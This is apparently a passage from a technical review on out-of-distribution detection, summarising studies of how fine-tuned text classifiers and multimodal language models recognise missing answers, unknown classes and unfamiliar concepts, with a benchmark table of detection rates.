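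The clearest evidence that longer fine-tuning harms out-of-distribution detection still comes from text classifiers. In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, detection kept getting worse long after the classifiers had converged, even without overfitting, and the paper recommends early stopping. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* found a decline with every training objective it compared. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, penalties meant to keep the model close to its pretrained state recovered only part of the lost performance. Much of this work tests detection on text from other collections, so it may overstate the harm for new classes, where the DINOv2 results suggest the opposite.

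### Asking for "none of these"

Multimodal language models take images or video along with text and answer in free-form text. In practice, they usually still choose from a list, although their design doesn't require them to.

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions about images. A model got credit only if it answered the original question correctly and declined the altered one, so it could not score well by refusing everything. Without any hint, LLaVA-1.5 did both on 0.6% of questions and GPT-4V on 49.0%. An instruction to answer "none of the above" if all the options were wrong raised these figures to 37.1% and 56.1%. GPT-4V answered 80.0% of the original questions correctly.

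*When No Answer Is Correct* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on newer models, using questions about videos. The table shows results on EgoSchema, a set of questions about long first-person videos. The last three columns give the share of altered questions on which the model detected that the right answer was missing: when "none of the above" was an option, when the instructions allowed it to reply "none", and when it had no hint.

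| Model | Accuracy on original questions | With the option | With permission | No hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 60.6% | 52.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.9% | 27.5% | 34.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 31.0% | 28.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 74.6% | 21.0% | 23.2% | 1.6% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 79.2% | 9.6% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

The most accurate model, InternVL3, was the worst at detecting a missing answer. The two tests use different questions and prompts, so the near-zero figures in the last column don't mean that models have got worse since GPT-4V. Miyai and colleagues found that telling a model to reply only with an option's letter made it much less likely to decline to answer.

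On another set of videos, reasoning step by step about each option raised Qwen3-VL's detection rate from 17.4% to 48.2% when "none of the above" was available. It also lowered accuracy on the original questions from 67.0% to 63.9% and lengthened the average answer from about 8 tokens to over 1,000.

Telling models more firmly to abstain also helps. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three leading models on questions made unanswerable in 22 ways, and an emphatic instruction raised the abstention rate from 1% to 41%. The models abstained more often when the question was flawed than when the image lacked the necessary information.

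Few tests give these models the ordinary task of an open-set classifier. *Beyond Retraining* (2025) gave GPT-4o a list of classes and told it to reply "unknown" for anything else. Performance dropped sharply on the datasets with longer lists (65 and 100 classes). Kisel and colleagues supplied all 1,000 ImageNet labels and found that models sometimes answered with a label that wasn't on the list, despite instructions to choose from it. This happens more often as the list grows. Such an answer could indicate an unlisted class, or it could be another name for a listed one. Standard scoring counts it as an error, while Kisel and colleagues' method replaces it with the nearest listed label.

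### How much scale has helped

When prompted, larger models can be much better at recognising a missing answer than smaller ones in the same family, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro compared with Flash. Without a prompt, no model in the video tests exceeded 2.4%. The most accurate CLIP-type classifier reduced the share of errors accepted only from 69% to 62%. Li and colleagues argue that scale can't fix the underlying mismatch, because a larger classifier still picks the best-fitting label.

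Newer vision-language models generally recognize more unusual concepts, but progress has been uneven. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models on images of 560 such concepts, including recent and fictional things. A concept counts as unknown to a model if the similarity between its picture and its name doesn't exceed a threshold set on 2,000 ordinary images. On the harder images, average recognition was 22.8% for models released in 2021, 48.4% for 2022, 41.1% for 2023 and 52.4% for 2025.

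Part of the jump after 2021 comes from the test's design, because Luo and colleagues chose the harder images by their low similarity scores from a 2021 CLIP model. On the full set, the average rose from 61.6% to 72.5% between 2021 and 2025. Web pictures can also score low because they don't show the intended concept. Recognising more concepts isn't enough for rejection, because a model that recognises a fox must still decline to call it a dog when "fox" isn't on the list of classes. None of these tests includes models released in the second half of 2026, which may do better.
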